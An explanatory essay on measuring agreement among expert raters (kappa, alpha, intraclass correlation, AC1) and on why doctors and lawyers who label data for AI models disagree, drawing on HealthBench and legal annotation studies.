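Fleiss' kappa does this for any number of raters. It uses the same formula, but Po is the share of rater pairs that agree, averaged over the cases. When three physicians vote two to one, only one of the three pairs agrees, so that case scores 1/3. The physicians in Lyu and colleagues' study were unanimous on 55.2% of their choices between two answers. If the remaining votes were all two to one, Po is 0.552 + 0.448 × 1/3, or about 0.70. If the physicians also chose the first and second answers equally often, expected agreement is 0.50 and Fleiss' kappa is about 0.40. For the two doctors, Fleiss' kappa is 0.375 whether their disagreements go both ways or all one way.

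Fleiss' kappa requires the same number of ratings for every case and counts all disagreements equally. Krippendorff's alpha drops both restrictions. Its formula is 1 − Do/De, where Do is the average disagreement between ratings of the same case and De is the average disagreement between ratings drawn from the whole pool. The researcher chooses how to measure disagreement. For numerical scores, the usual choice is the squared difference, so a 6 against a 7 counts as 1 and a 1 against a 7 counts as 36. For simple categories, any mismatch counts as 1, and alpha is almost the same as Fleiss' kappa. For the two doctors, alpha is 0.378. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these statistics, treats alpha for two raters as equivalent to Cohen's kappa, but the two can differ. In the example with the lenient doctor, alpha stays at 0.378 while Cohen's kappa rises to 0.41.

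The choice of distance can change alpha a great deal. In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five people read 40 newspaper articles about an election and rated how strong each article made the challenger look, on a four-step scale from sure loser to likely winner. For the same ratings, alpha is 0.76 if small disagreements count for less than large ones, and 0.48 if all disagreements count equally.

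Medical researchers often use the intraclass correlation for numerical scores. It is the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between the items rather than from differences between raters or random error. Say one doctor gives three answers 3, 5 and 7, and another gives them 2, 4 and 6. They rank the answers identically, but the second is always a point stricter. James lists six versions of the intraclass correlation, which treat this gap differently. A version that measures only whether these particular doctors are consistent gives 1. A version that treats them as a random sample of doctors and measures whether their scores match gives 0.89. A developer who wants to know what other doctors would say needs the version for sampled raters, and needs to have chosen the raters at random from those doctors.

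Some agreement statistics give the reliability of the panel's average score rather than one member's. If a single doctor's scores have a reliability of 0.40, the average of three doctors' scores has a reliability of 0.67, and the average of nine has 0.86. Both kinds of figure can be correct for the same panel, so a reader has to check which one the developer reported.

### When almost every verdict is the same

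In *ragR* (Rehman, Lu and colleagues, 2026), two people and an automated judge labeled the same material. In one task, the two people read 30 statements about *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and decided whether a set of passages supported each one. One said yes to all 30 and the other said yes to 29. Their raw agreement was 0.967, but their kappa was 0.

Kappa was 0 because one annotator always said yes. Observed and expected agreement were therefore both equal to the rate at which the other annotator said yes, 0.967. Kappa would still have been 0 if the other annotator had rejected more statements. It would have been 1 if both had rejected the same single statement, and undefined if both had accepted all 30, because the formula would have divided 0 by 0.

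Researchers call this the prevalence problem. Gwet's AC1, a popular alternative, uses an estimate of chance agreement that shrinks as one category becomes dominant. With two categories, the estimate is 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share of yes verdicts. Here p is 0.983, chance agreement is 0.033, and AC1 is 0.966.

Artstein and Poesio argue that the low kappa is justified, because reliable raters must be able to tell the categories apart. Someone who said yes to everything without reading would also have matched the second annotator on 29 of the 30 statements. With only one doubtful statement, we can't tell from the data whether these two people would recognise an unsupported claim. Neither the kappa of zero nor the AC1 of 0.966 is therefore good evidence of how careful or skilled they were.

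In medicine, the rare verdict is often the important one. Suppose two doctors check 1,000 answers for dangerous advice. They both flag the same 10, and each flags another 10 that the other accepts. They agree on 98% of the answers, and AC1 is also 0.98. Kappa is 0.49, close to the 50% of each doctor's flagged answers that the other also flagged. That 50% is more useful than the overall agreement to someone who wants to keep dangerous advice out of a model.

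In a similar case from Rehman and colleagues' own results, their automated judge checked 175 statements from answers about a policy document and agreed with the human annotators 93.1% of the time on average. AC1 was 0.926, which the researchers call very strong agreement. But kappa was −0.01, because the judge and the humans seldom marked the same statements as unsupported. The two humans reached a kappa of 0.615 with each other on the same statements, so agreement well above chance was possible.

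Numerical scores have a similar problem. In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), two annotators rated the coherence of AI-written justifications from 0 to 10. Their average scores were within one point of each other 92% of the time, but alpha was −0.043. The justifications were probably all about equally coherent, so the small differences between annotators were as large as the differences between justifications. The low alpha shows that these scores can't rank the justifications, but it doesn't show that the annotators seriously disagreed.

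When two raters each give a pass or fail verdict, a developer could avoid most of this confusion by publishing four counts: both pass, both fail, only the first rater passes, and only the second rater passes. Readers could then calculate whichever statistic they wanted.

### Where 0.67 and 0.80 come from

Many researchers in language technology treat an agreement score of 0.80 as reliable and anything from 0.67 to 0.80 as good enough for tentative conclusions. *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) traces the 0.80 threshold to a comment in Klaus Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis, the systematic coding of material such as newspaper articles. Krippendorff observed that correlations between two hand-coded variables tended to be insignificant when reliability was below 0.80. This observation concerns one practical use of coded data and has no obvious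 bearing on whether a label is good enough to train a medical model.

Carletta's 1996 paper introduced the agreement thresholds of 0.67 and 0.80 to language research, along with Krippendorff's warning that the acceptable level depends entirely on how the data will be used. Later researchers mostly used the thresholds without heeding the warning. According to Artstein and Poesio, Krippendorff had been very tentative about 0.67, and later called even 0.80 "a pretty low standard".

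Medical researchers more often use a scale from Landis and Koch's *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977). They called a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They described the divisions as "clearly arbitrary" and offered the labels as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists diagnosed multiple sclerosis from patients' records.

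The same raw agreement can produce kappas with different labels. The two doctors agreed on 80% of answers and have a kappa of 0.375, which is fair. Borgohain and Mariathas used three language models to sort HealthBench criteria into factual, procedural and normative ones. The models also agreed 80% of the time, but their kappa was 0.43, which is moderate, because the agreement expected by chance was 65% rather than the doctors' 68%.

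These conventions are still in use, and they conflict. *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification* (2026) applies Landis and Koch's labels to a model that reads child welfare records. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats 0.6 as acceptable and 0.8 as strong. *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (2025) treats an alpha of 0.667 as moderate and 0.8 as strong. A kappa of 0.65 is therefore substantial, acceptable, or too low for even a tentative conclusion, depending on which convention an author cites.

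Reidsma and Carletta also tested whether a kappa of 0.80 makes labels reliable enough to train a model on. They created artificial data with known correct labels, added mistakes, and trained a small neural network on it. Random mistakes had little effect on what the network learned, even at a low kappa. When the simulated labeler used one label too often, the network learned to overuse it too. The test labels had the same bias, so the network could appear more accurate than it was. If the real pattern in the data was weak, this happened even with a kappa above 0.80. The simulation had only five labels and one input feature, so the exact numbers won't carry over to a medical model, but it shows that the kind of disagreement can matter more than the amount.

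### What goes into one rating

To distinguish kinds of disagreement, a researcher can treat each score as a sum:

score = overall average + item effect + rater effect + rater-by-item effect + occasion effect

Suppose doctors score answers from 1 to 7 and the average score is 4. One doctor gives an answer a 3.

| Part of the score | What happened | Effect | Kind of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | Doctors on the panel generally like this answer | +1 | None |
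| Rater | This doctor scores everything strictly | −0.5 | Level noise |
| Rater-by-item | She has a lasting distrust of the drug it recommends | −1 | Pattern noise |
| Occasion | She is tired today | −0.5 | Occasion noise |

The names in the last column come from *Noise* (2021), a book on professional judgment by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. Borgohain and Mariathas apply them to HealthBench. Landis and Koch's two neurologists show level noise clearly. The one in Winnipeg diagnosed certain multiple sclerosis in 84 of 149 Winnipeg patients, and the one in New Orleans diagnosed it in 44 of the same patients.

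If several doctors score the same answers, each answer's average score estimates the item effect, and each doctor's average score estimates the rater effect. From these, a researcher would expect this doctor to give the answer 4.5, but she gave it 3. The 1.5-point difference could come from her distrust of the drug, from tiredness, or from both. Hiring more doctors wouldn't separate these causes, because each would bring their own lasting opinions and bad days.

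The researcher would have to show her the same answer again, after enough time for her to forget the first score. Her distrust of the drug would still affect the second score, but her tiredness on the first day would not. Suppose that, across many answers, the part of her scores that the averages can't explain has a variance of 1.0, and the differences between her first and second scores have a variance of 0.8. Each difference contains two separate occasion effects, so occasion noise accounts for half of 0.8, or 0.4, and pattern noise for the remaining 0.6.

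No physician in the HealthBench sample graded the same case twice, so Borgohain and Mariathas could not separate pattern noise from occasion noise. Both are included in the 81.8% of the variance in verdicts that their model left unexplained. That share also includes real differences between the chatbot's responses, because the model had no term for the individual case.

If a developer has money for one more reading of each answer, who should do it depends on the main kind of noise. The same doctor can read the answers again if most of the noise is occasion noise, but if most of it is pattern noise, she will repeat her opinion of the drug, and the developer needs someone else.

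The item effect represents the panel members' shared judgment of an answer, which can differ from the answer's quality. If every doctor on the panel dislikes long answers, long answers will have low item effects. The intraclass correlation will then count this shared dislike as a real difference between answers, making the panel look more reliable.

### Two unanimous panels

In another hypothetical set of 100 chatbot answers, 50 are clearly good, 30 are clearly bad and 20 are borderline. The borderline answers tell someone with a headache to rest and see a doctor if it lasts a week. Every doctor on one panel finds this sensible and passes all 20. The doctors on a second panel all fail them because they think the chatbot should have asked about warning signs first. Both panels grade the other 80 answers the same way.

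Within each panel, raw agreement, kappa, alpha and the intraclass correlation are all 1. Between the panels, raw agreement is 0.80. One panel passes 70 answers and the other 50, so expected agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.60, just below "substantial". The panels disagree on 20 answers, and whether those pass depends on which panel the developer hired. A developer who hired only one panel would see perfect agreement and no sign of the dispute.

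Ratings are reliable when raters reproduce one another's results, and valid when they measure what they are supposed to measure. If a study of patients later showed that 10 of the 20 borderline answers were safe and 10 were not, each panel would have been wrong about 10 answers even though its raters agreed perfectly. People may be tempted to use agreement as a substitute for such a test when it is hard to run, as with the two replies about the wound.

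Agreement statistics are still somewhat useful for detecting problems. Artstein and Poesio point out that if raters contradict one another, either some are wrong or the categories don't suit the material. But agreement can't rule out a shared mistake, and James warns that groups of similar experts risk amplifying the biases they share.

For Hayes and Krippendorff, reliability also depends on whether a panel's ratings are exchangeable with ratings from other sets of observers. They infer this from agreement within the panel only if the raters work independently from common instructions and are ordinary enough that someone else could find similar raters.

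The panels that train models often don't meet these conditions. The Chinese health assistant's scorers had to settle on one verdict, and InstructGPT's labelers could consult the researchers. Artstein and Poesio say that ratings reached through such discussions can't be used to measure whether other people would give the same ones. They also warn against relying on long-term collaborators, who may agree because they know what the project is for.

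Carletta proposed giving written instructions to people with no special knowledge and seeing whether they agreed. This works if the instructions contain everything a rater needs, but it can't work for judgments about a drug dose or a point of contract law. There the developer is paying for knowledge that isn't in the instructions, so only other experts can repeat the judgments.

Even when an agreement statistic has a margin of error, it still needs to be checked with other raters. In the newspaper example, Hayes and Krippendorff calculate a 95% confidence interval of 0.71 to 0.81 for alpha by repeatedly resampling pairs of ratings from the same five people. The interval accounts for chance in which articles and ratings were sampled, but not for how alpha might differ with five other readers.

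## How far doctors and lawyers agree

Real experts rarely agree as fully as the members of those two imaginary panels. The HealthBench physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They passed 77% of responses overall, and two physicians passing responses at random at that rate would have disagreed on 35.4% of cases. Chance-corrected agreement is therefore about 0.36, almost the same as for the two doctors who agreed on 80 answers out of 100.

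### Why the HealthBench physicians disagreed

Borgohain and Mariathas calculated how much of the variance in the 60,896 verdicts came from differences between the 186 physicians, how much from differences between the 34 criteria, and how much neither explained.

| Source | Share of variance | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% | Some physicians pass more responses than others |
| Criterion | 15.8% | Responses meet some criteria more often than others |
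| Residual | 81.8% | Differences between responses, and physicians' different views of the same response |

Few of the physicians were consistently strict or lenient. When the researchers removed the verdicts of seven outliers, the share of disputed cases fell by only 0.06 percentage points, so a developer couldn't remove much of the disagreement by dismissing the harshest graders. But which physician grades a particular answer may still matter a great deal, because the remaining variation includes pattern noise, such as one doctor's lasting distrust of a drug.

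The physicians disagreed 64% as often as random graders would have (22.5% against 35.4%). By a rough calculation, then, about 64% of the variance comes from disagreement about the same case, and the other 36% comes from differences between cases that the physicians agreed on. The criterion accounts for about 16 of those 36 points. The residual therefore consists of about 64 points from disagreement between physicians and about 20 from real differences between responses.

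Borgohain and Mariathas then tried to predict which cases physicians would dispute, and mostly failed. The criterion explained only 4 to 7% of the variation in disagreement. Physicians disputed 30.0% of cases about whether the chatbot asked for missing context and 19.2% of those about whether it hedged properly, with the other themes in between. Criteria with more value-laden wording led to slightly more disputes. No two of the 26 medical specialties differed by more than chance could explain.

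The researchers also trained programs to predict disputes from the text. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a program that used simple features such as word counts scored 0.58, and one that used a numerical summary of the text's meaning scored 0.485. Another team had scored 0.78 predicting disagreement about retinal photographs, so disputes may be easier to predict when experts grade images on a fixed scale. For chatbot answers, a developer still has to ask at least two physicians to find out which cases are contentious.

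Missing information was the most useful clue to disagreement. In a separate exercise, physicians had tagged many of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Some conversations left out facts or used ambiguous wording, which a follow-up question could fix. Others raised questions that have no settled medical answer. Borgohain and Mariathas matched these tags to 8,526 cases.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Share disputed |
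|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only unsettled medicine | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing information or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

The odds of a dispute (disputed cases divided by undisputed ones) were 2.55 times as high when information was missing or the wording was ambiguous. Missing information alone seems to have a smaller effect. For conversations separately tagged as lacking enough context, the odds were 1.56 times as high, with physicians disputing 35.3% of these cases and 25.8% of those with enough context.

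The effect makes sense. If a user writes only that their chest hurts, one physician may picture a 25-year-old who has just lifted weights and another a 70-year-old smoker, and they will want different answers. But the three categories explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it remains unexplained.

More surprisingly, physicians agreed just as consistently when the medicine was unsettled. The likely reason is that somebody had already written the criteria. Two physicians who would treat a patient differently can still agree that a response tells the patient the evidence is uncertain. The physicians might have disagreed much more if each had written their own criteria. The result shows that physicians can apply a fixed criterion as consistently to uncertain medicine as to settled medicine, but not that they agree about uncertain medicine.

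Exactly two physicians gave a verdict in 94.1% of cases, so a split could mean that the profession is evenly divided or that one physician holds a view that nine in ten colleagues would reject. The dataset also omits the physicians' specialties. Borgohain and Mariathas inferred them from the kind of case each physician graded most often, and found that physicians who graded within their own specialty disagreed no less than those who graded outside it. Since the inference was often uncertain, they could easily have missed a real effect.

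### Agreement about diagnoses

Physicians might agree more about what is wrong with a patient than about how good a chatbot's answer is, but earlier studies that Borgohain and Mariathas cite suggest that this depends heavily on the diagnosis. When Elmore and colleagues (2015) compared pathologists' readings of breast biopsies with an expert panel's diagnoses, the two matched 75.3% of the time overall but only 48% for atypia, in which cells look abnormal but are not cancerous.

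Jackson and colleagues (2017) had pathologists read the same biopsies twice. For atypia, a pathologist's second diagnosis matched the first only 53% of the time. The pathologists agreed with themselves little more often than with the panel, which suggests that many of the biopsies were close to a boundary and could fall on either side of it on a given day. If the pathologists had belonged to rival schools, each would have been more consistent from one reading to the next.

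Psychiatrists usually have no slide to look at. Regier and colleagues (2013) report field trials of the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders, in which different clinicians separately assessed the same patients. Across 23 diagnoses, the lowest kappa was below 0.20 and the highest was between 0.60 and 0.79. The kappa for major depression was only 0.28, even though the manual lists its symptoms and how many a patient must have. Some of the disagreement may have arisen because patients told the clinicians different things, such as mentioning sleepless nights to only one of them. This can't happen when physicians grade the same written conversation.

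In *Artificial Intelligence for American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status Classification*, Soerensen, Froeslev-Friis and colleagues (2026) sent the same 20 written descriptions of patients to 228 anesthesiologists in Denmark, England and India, who assigned each patient to a class. The classes start at I, for a healthy person, and rise with the seriousness of the patient's illnesses. At least 70% of the anesthesiologists chose the same class for only five of the patients. For eight others, the most common class received 55 to 69% of the votes, and for the remaining seven, less than 55%.

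Two anesthesiologists will often disagree even when 70% of the group chooses the same answer, which the researchers call a strong consensus. If 70% choose class II and 30% choose class III, two picked at random will agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If the split is 55 to 45, they will agree about half the time.

Soerensen and colleagues used the class participants chose most often as their reference standard, and they note that it represents collective judgment rather than accuracy. When two classes tied, they used the lower one. They recruited partly by asking anesthesiologists to forward the survey to colleagues, so the group may have been more alike than anesthesiologists in general. Besides choosing a class, participants could ask for more information or a physical examination, and many did so for the patients they disagreed about.

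The researchers also gave the descriptions to four chatbots, nine times each. Claude 4 Sonnet chose the same class all nine times for every patient, but for three patients the anesthesiologists most often chose a different one. The chatbots differed from the standard mostly on patients the anesthesiologists disagreed about. So a model's consistency doesn't show that the profession agrees with it, or even that the profession has a single view.

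Hiring more experienced doctors may not get a developer more agreement. Soerensen and colleagues describe a German study of 684 surgical patients in which senior anesthesiologists did not agree significantly more often than junior ones. Agreement was lower for patients with more illnesses.

### Agreement among lawyers

French courts sometimes apply an article of the Civil Code without citing it. Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026), in *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, paired passages from court decisions with articles the court might have been applying. Two of the researchers, both trained in French civil law, independently judged 1,015 pairs. They agreed on 66.6% of them, with a kappa of 0.33, and disagreed on the other 339.

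In one disputed passage, a court said that a copy of a credit offer was only "a beginning of proof in writing", a phrase that appears in article 1361. One researcher thought the court was applying that article, but the other thought it wasn't, because consumer credit falls under a different code with its own rules of proof. Both had read the passage correctly, but they disagreed about the boundary between the two bodies of law.

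A third researcher settled the disputes and decided that the court had not applied the article in 92.6% of the disputed pairs. The final dataset therefore has 450 pairs in which the court applied the article (44%), but it would have had 764 (75%) if the researcher had accepted every disputed pair. One person's reading thus greatly affected how often French courts appear to apply an article without naming it.

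The low agreement is partly due to how the researchers chose the pairs. They wanted difficult cases, so they kept only pairs that OpenAI's o3 model had accepted as examples. The same two researchers agreed on 98 of 100 pairs that o3 had rejected. An agreement score depends on the cases as well as the experts, so comparing the French kappa with one from medicine would not show that doctors agree more than lawyers.

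Differences in raters' strictness sometimes affect agreement much more than they did in HealthBench. Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *AIReg-Bench*, asked six people with legal training whether fictional AI systems complied with the European Union's AI Act. Each of 120 descriptions had three raters, who scored the chance of compliance from 1 to 5. Alpha was 0.651. One rater tended to score about 0.9 points low and another 0.6 points high, and without these two, alpha would have been 0.786. The researchers kept both because they didn't want to exclude people after seeing the results. The difference from HealthBench may be partly due to the scale, since a strict rater can show more strictness on a five-point scale than by choosing between pass and fail.

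Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues (2025) report an even lower score in *JUDGEBERT*. They had GPT-4 Turbo simplify 297 extracts from Canadian insurance forms and asked five law students to score how well each kept its legal meaning. This is a subtle question because, for example, a bicycle counts as a vehicle but not as an automobile in Quebec law, so replacing one word with the other can change who is insured. The students agreed only 26% of the time, and alpha was 0.10.

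Three of the five students often gave the top score of 10, while the other two more often gave a 1, which meant that the simplified text was plainly wrong. Beauchemin and colleagues used the average as the final score. If three students give an extract 10 and two give it 1, the average is 6.4, which on their scale suggests a slightly imprecise text. A model trained on that score would learn a judgment that none of the five students made.

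Experience doesn't seem to produce agreement among lawyers either. In Martin, Whitehouse and colleagues' *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (2024), three groups checked ten procurement contracts against a list of requirements. Agreement, measured by Cronbach's alpha, was 0.72 among senior lawyers, 0.77 among junior lawyers and a perfect 1.0 among staff at outsourcing firms, who review contracts in bulk. Alpha tends to rise with the number of raters and ignores consistent differences in strictness, so the small gap between senior and junior lawyers may mean nothing. The researchers work for Onit, a legal software company, and we can't learn much about lawyers in general from ten contracts.

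The researchers treated the majority view of the senior lawyers as correct, although the senior lawyers agreed with one another less than any other group did. By this standard, the outsourced staff missed about 18% of the legal issues. They still agreed completely with one another, perhaps because they applied the list in the same mechanical way.

Anyone who trains a model on published legal data will probably not see where the experts disagreed. In *I beg to differ*, Braun (2023) examined how the creators of legal datasets handled disagreement and found that every dataset had removed all traces of it. The accompanying papers often gave little information about how the original labels became the final ones. Floro and colleagues' dataset is valuable partly because they reported which answers the experts had disputed. This let them show that their best system, a combination of several models,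 wrongly found an article in 14.3% of disputed pairs and 8.4% of undisputed pairs where the final answer was no. A single accuracy figure would have hidden this difference, along with the possibility that some of the errors were reasonable readings that the third researcher happened to reject.

### Four causes of disagreement

Two experts may give different answers because one made a careless mistake, they lacked information, their instructions were vague, or they judge the matter differently. A developer needs to know the reason, since each calls for a different response.

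| Cause | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | A lawyer overlooks the word "not" | Having the same person look again |
| Missing information | A user mentions chest pain but not their age | Adding the missing fact |
| Vague instructions | A guide asks for references to "law" without saying whether technical standards count | Rewriting the guide |
| Differing judgment | Two doctors disagree about how much risk is acceptable | Deciding whose judgment to follow, or keeping both answers |

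van Dijck, Aguilera and Chakravarthy (2024), in *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation*, tried to separate slips from real disagreement. Eight law students, each working on certain categories, marked obligations, prohibitions, definitions and other elements in 200 provisions of EU law. They then learned where they had disagreed, but not what the others had chosen, and could change their answers. Alpha rose from 0.49 to 0.71 for prohibitions but only from 0.25 to 0.35 for powers, which are abilities to impose rules on others. Students had probably overlooked some prohibitions and noticed them on a second reading, whereas rereading didn't help them much with what counts as a power. Some of the improvement may not be real, because a student who learns that an answer is in dispute can guess what the others chose and switch to it.

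In the next stage, one of the researchers corrected the remaining mistakes, intending to leave any real disagreements alone. Alpha rose to 0.98 for prohibitions and from 0.73 to 0.89 for obligations. The researchers found these figures suspiciously high and concluded that their colleague had probably also applied his own interpretation, which is hard for an outsider to distinguish from correcting mistakes.

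Missing information affected the experts in Xu, Santosh and colleagues' *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023). Two specialists in human rights law read the facts of 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. For each right the applicant said a state had violated, they predicted the outcome and highlighted the words that supported their prediction. Across the 76 allegations, the average kappa for the highlighted words was only 0.24. This measure is demanding because two lawyers can rely on the same fact but highlight different amounts of text.

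Agreement was much lower for allegations that the court's public database left out than for those it listed (0.09 against 0.28). The researchers had restored the missing allegations by hand, but the specialists still didn't know which complaints were central to a case. Agreement was also lower for Article 6, the right to a fair trial, than for other articles (0.15 against 0.26). Article 6 has several parts, and nobody had told the specialists which one the applicant was relying on. A lawyer in practice would look this up. When a developer cuts a case down to a short text for labeling, experts may disagree about things they wouldn't dispute at work.

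Vague instructions are fairly easy to recognise once someone points out the gap. In van Dijck and colleagues' study, one student marked a technical standard for barcodes as a reference to law and another didn't. Either choice was defensible, and one more sentence in the guide would have settled every later case.

Better instructions don't always work. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (Koref, Held and colleagues, 2025) examines whether Czech judges reason formalistically. Suppose a party has 15 days to appeal and files on day 16 because their lawyer was in hospital. A formalistic judge would reject the appeal because the statute allows no exceptions, while another judge might accept it because the rule isn't meant to punish people for an emergency. The researchers refined their labeling guide on more than 200 trial decisions and trained four law students for weeks. The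 students then labeled 272 decisions, and at least two students read each one.

The students' agreement on whether the judge had been formalistic in a decision as a whole reached a kappa of 0.65. Their agreement on individual arguments varied by type. In the first part of the work, alpha was 0.95 for arguments from earlier cases, which usually contain a citation, but 0.20 for arguments from practical consequences. The researchers had already tried clearer definitions, more examples and flowcharts, with modest results. They found few obvious mistakes and thought there were good reasons for both answers in most disagreements. They blamed legal theorists' categories, which they considered too imprecise for real decisions.

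A developer can always raise agreement by making the instructions more specific. If a guide tells students to count every mention of cost as an argument from practical consequences, they will agree more often. But whoever writes that rule has decided the disputed cases for them, so the higher score would show that the students can follow the rule, not that legal scholars would accept it.

Repeat ratings can separate pattern noise from occasion noise, and can also help to tell differing judgment from slips. In van Dijck and colleagues' study, the students labeled 20 of the provisions a second time. For rights, each student's two sets of labels matched fairly well, with kappas from 0.62 to 1, but agreement between students was only 0.46 even after they had revised their answers. Each student may have had a stable but different idea of what a right is. This is weak evidence because each student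 had found only one to three rights in those 20 provisions.

However, one student's two sets of labels for conditional rules ("if this, then that") had a kappa of −0.08, although the same student's kappas with the other two on the full set were above 0.7. The researchers conclude that students sometimes considered several answers justified and didn't always pick the same one. In such cases, people disagree with themselves as well as with each other, much as the pathologists did when they changed their minds about atypia.

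Relying on one expert is therefore risky. Van Dijck and colleagues warn that a model trained on a single expert's labels may learn to reproduce what that person did rather than what other experts would do. With only one set of labels, a developer can't see where experts disagree or find out which of the four causes is at work.

### Outcomes and courts

When doctors disagree about a case, later events sometimes show who was right. If two doctors disagree about whether a patient's wrist is broken, a scan a week later may show whether it is. A developer can then use the scan result as the target instead of the panel's opinion, so the target no longer depends on who was on the panel.

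Most of the medical disputes above are harder to settle. Atypia raises a woman's risk of breast cancer, but many women who have it never develop cancer, so a woman's staying healthy doesn't prove the diagnosis was wrong. The anesthesiologists' classes have a similar problem. Soerensen and colleagues note that patients in higher classes do worse on average, but the classes leave out frailty and the risks of the operation itself. A researcher could test across thousands of patients whether one group's classes predicted complications better than another's, but the scale's creators meant it to describe a patient's health before surgery. Disputes about chatbot answers, such as the one over the two replies about the wound, can be even harder to settle.

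Lawyers can't check their reading of a statute against a scan, but a court can settle what it means. Unlike a panel of labelers, a court has legal authority, so its ruling changes what counts as the correct answer, at least in its own jurisdiction and until a higher court or the legislature changes it. A lawyer who predicted a different ruling may have had the better argument, but would be wrong to tell a client after the ruling that the law was otherwise.

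In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that general legal terms have a core of settled meaning and a penumbra of doubtful cases. A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly applies to a car. Until a court decides, competent lawyers can disagree about whether it applies to a bicycle or a child's electric toy car. Agreement with other lawyers on core cases is a reasonable test of whether an expert knows the law, but a lawyer who knows the law well can still be in the minority on a doubtful case.

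Floro and colleagues think many of their disputed passages may belong to the penumbra, where it is doubtful whether a rule applies. A court can simply say that a rule applies in a clear case, but in a doubtful one it must examine the facts closely, and the sentence that applies the rule can look like a description of those facts. The third researcher attributed 43.4% of the disputes to passages that only described facts or a party's claims, which fits this explanation. The researchers admit they can't rule out others.

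A court can also move a question from the penumbra into the core. Xu and colleagues expected their two specialists to agree less on cases that had divided the judges, but they agreed more (0.34 against 0.22). They suggest that these questions were difficult when the court heard them but that later cases had since settled the law. This would explain the finding, but they proposed it after seeing the result and had no measure of how far specialists agreed when the cases were heard. If they are right, legal labels need dates, because a dataset from before an important ruling could record a disagreement that no longer exists or an agreement that the ruling has made wrong.

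Until a court rules on a doubtful legal question, a panel's answer is only a prediction or an opinion, but a dataset can easily make it look like settled law. In the worst disagreement in Marino and colleagues' study, one legal expert gave a fictional credit-scoring system a 1 for compliance with the AI Act's rules on risk management, and two gave it a 5. The benchmark uses the median score, 5, so a model that agrees with the dissenting expert is scored as making the largest possible error, even though no court will ever decide who was right about a fictional system.

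## Whether another panel would have set the same target

In the AI Act benchmark, the "correct" score for the credit-scoring system was 5, the median of two experts' 5s and a third expert's 1. Suppose that a third of all qualified lawyers would give the system a 1 and the rest would give it a 5. Three lawyers drawn at random would then produce a median of 1 about 26% of the time. If the profession were evenly divided, a median of 1 would be as likely as a median of 5. Three scores aren't enough to tell which of these splits is closer to the real one.

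An idiosyncratic consensus is a verdict that one panel agrees on but an equally qualified panel would not reach. The two imaginary panels that graded advice about headaches each had one, since each was unanimous but they reached opposite verdicts. A mistake shared by the whole profession is a different problem, because a second panel would repeat it. An idiosyncratic consensus can be correct if the panel knows something that most of its colleagues haven't learned yet.

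Someone has to choose who counts as "equally qualified." A second panel of surgeons might agree with the first panel's verdict on an operation even if a panel that included family doctors disagreed. In that case, whether the surgeons' verdict is idiosyncratic depends on whether family doctors are qualified to judge the operation.

### From agreement to truth

When experts agree, people usually take this as a reason to think that they are right. The reasoning needs three premises:

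1. The question has a right answer.
2. Each expert is more likely to get it right than wrong.
3. The experts don't tend to make the same mistakes.

When a question has no right answer, such as how much risk of falling is worth accepting for a good night's sleep, agreement among the experts shows only that they want similar things.

How likely an expert is to be right depends on the work. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2009 paper by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who concluded that experts' intuition is reliable when their field has regular patterns and they have had long practice with feedback. An anesthesiologist often finds out within minutes whether a dose was too high. A doctor who grades chatbot answers usually doesn't learn what happened to the user, so skill at treating patients may not fully carry over to grading.

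Condorcet's theorem, which Coyne used to explain why agreement can support an answer, shows how much the experts gain from numbers if all three premises hold. Suppose five experts answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.84

Unanimity is much stronger evidence. All five experts are right 16.8% of the time and all five are wrong only 0.24% of the time, so a unanimous verdict is right in nearly 99% of cases. But if each expert is right only 40% of the time, perhaps because the profession still teaches an outdated treatment, the majority is right just 32% of the time, and adding more such experts lowers that figure further.

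Even in the favorable case, a second panel of five would reach the same majority verdict as the first only 73% of the time. One disagreement therefore proves little about the first panel. Researchers need to compare the two panels on many questions to find out whether the first panel's verdicts are idiosyncratic.

### Experts who make the same mistakes

Independence is the hardest premise to satisfy. Suppose that experts give numerical scores, that each expert's error has the same variance, and that any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ. Averaging the scores of n experts divides the variance of the error by n if ρ is 0. Otherwise, the variance is (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n times that of a single expert. The panel is therefore as accurate as a smaller number of independent experts:

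effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, nine experts count as 9 / 5, or 1.8, independent experts. A hundred count as 1.98, and no panel of any size counts as more than 2. With a correlation of 0.1, nine experts count as 5. Survey researchers use the same formula to calculate how much information they lose by interviewing neighbors, who tend to resemble one another. The formula applies to averages and not exactly to majority votes, but mistakes the experts share weaken a majority in a similar way.

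A developer can't calculate ρ from the panel's scores alone. Two doctors may give the same score because both are right or because both are wrong in the same way, and the developer can't tell which without knowing the right answer.

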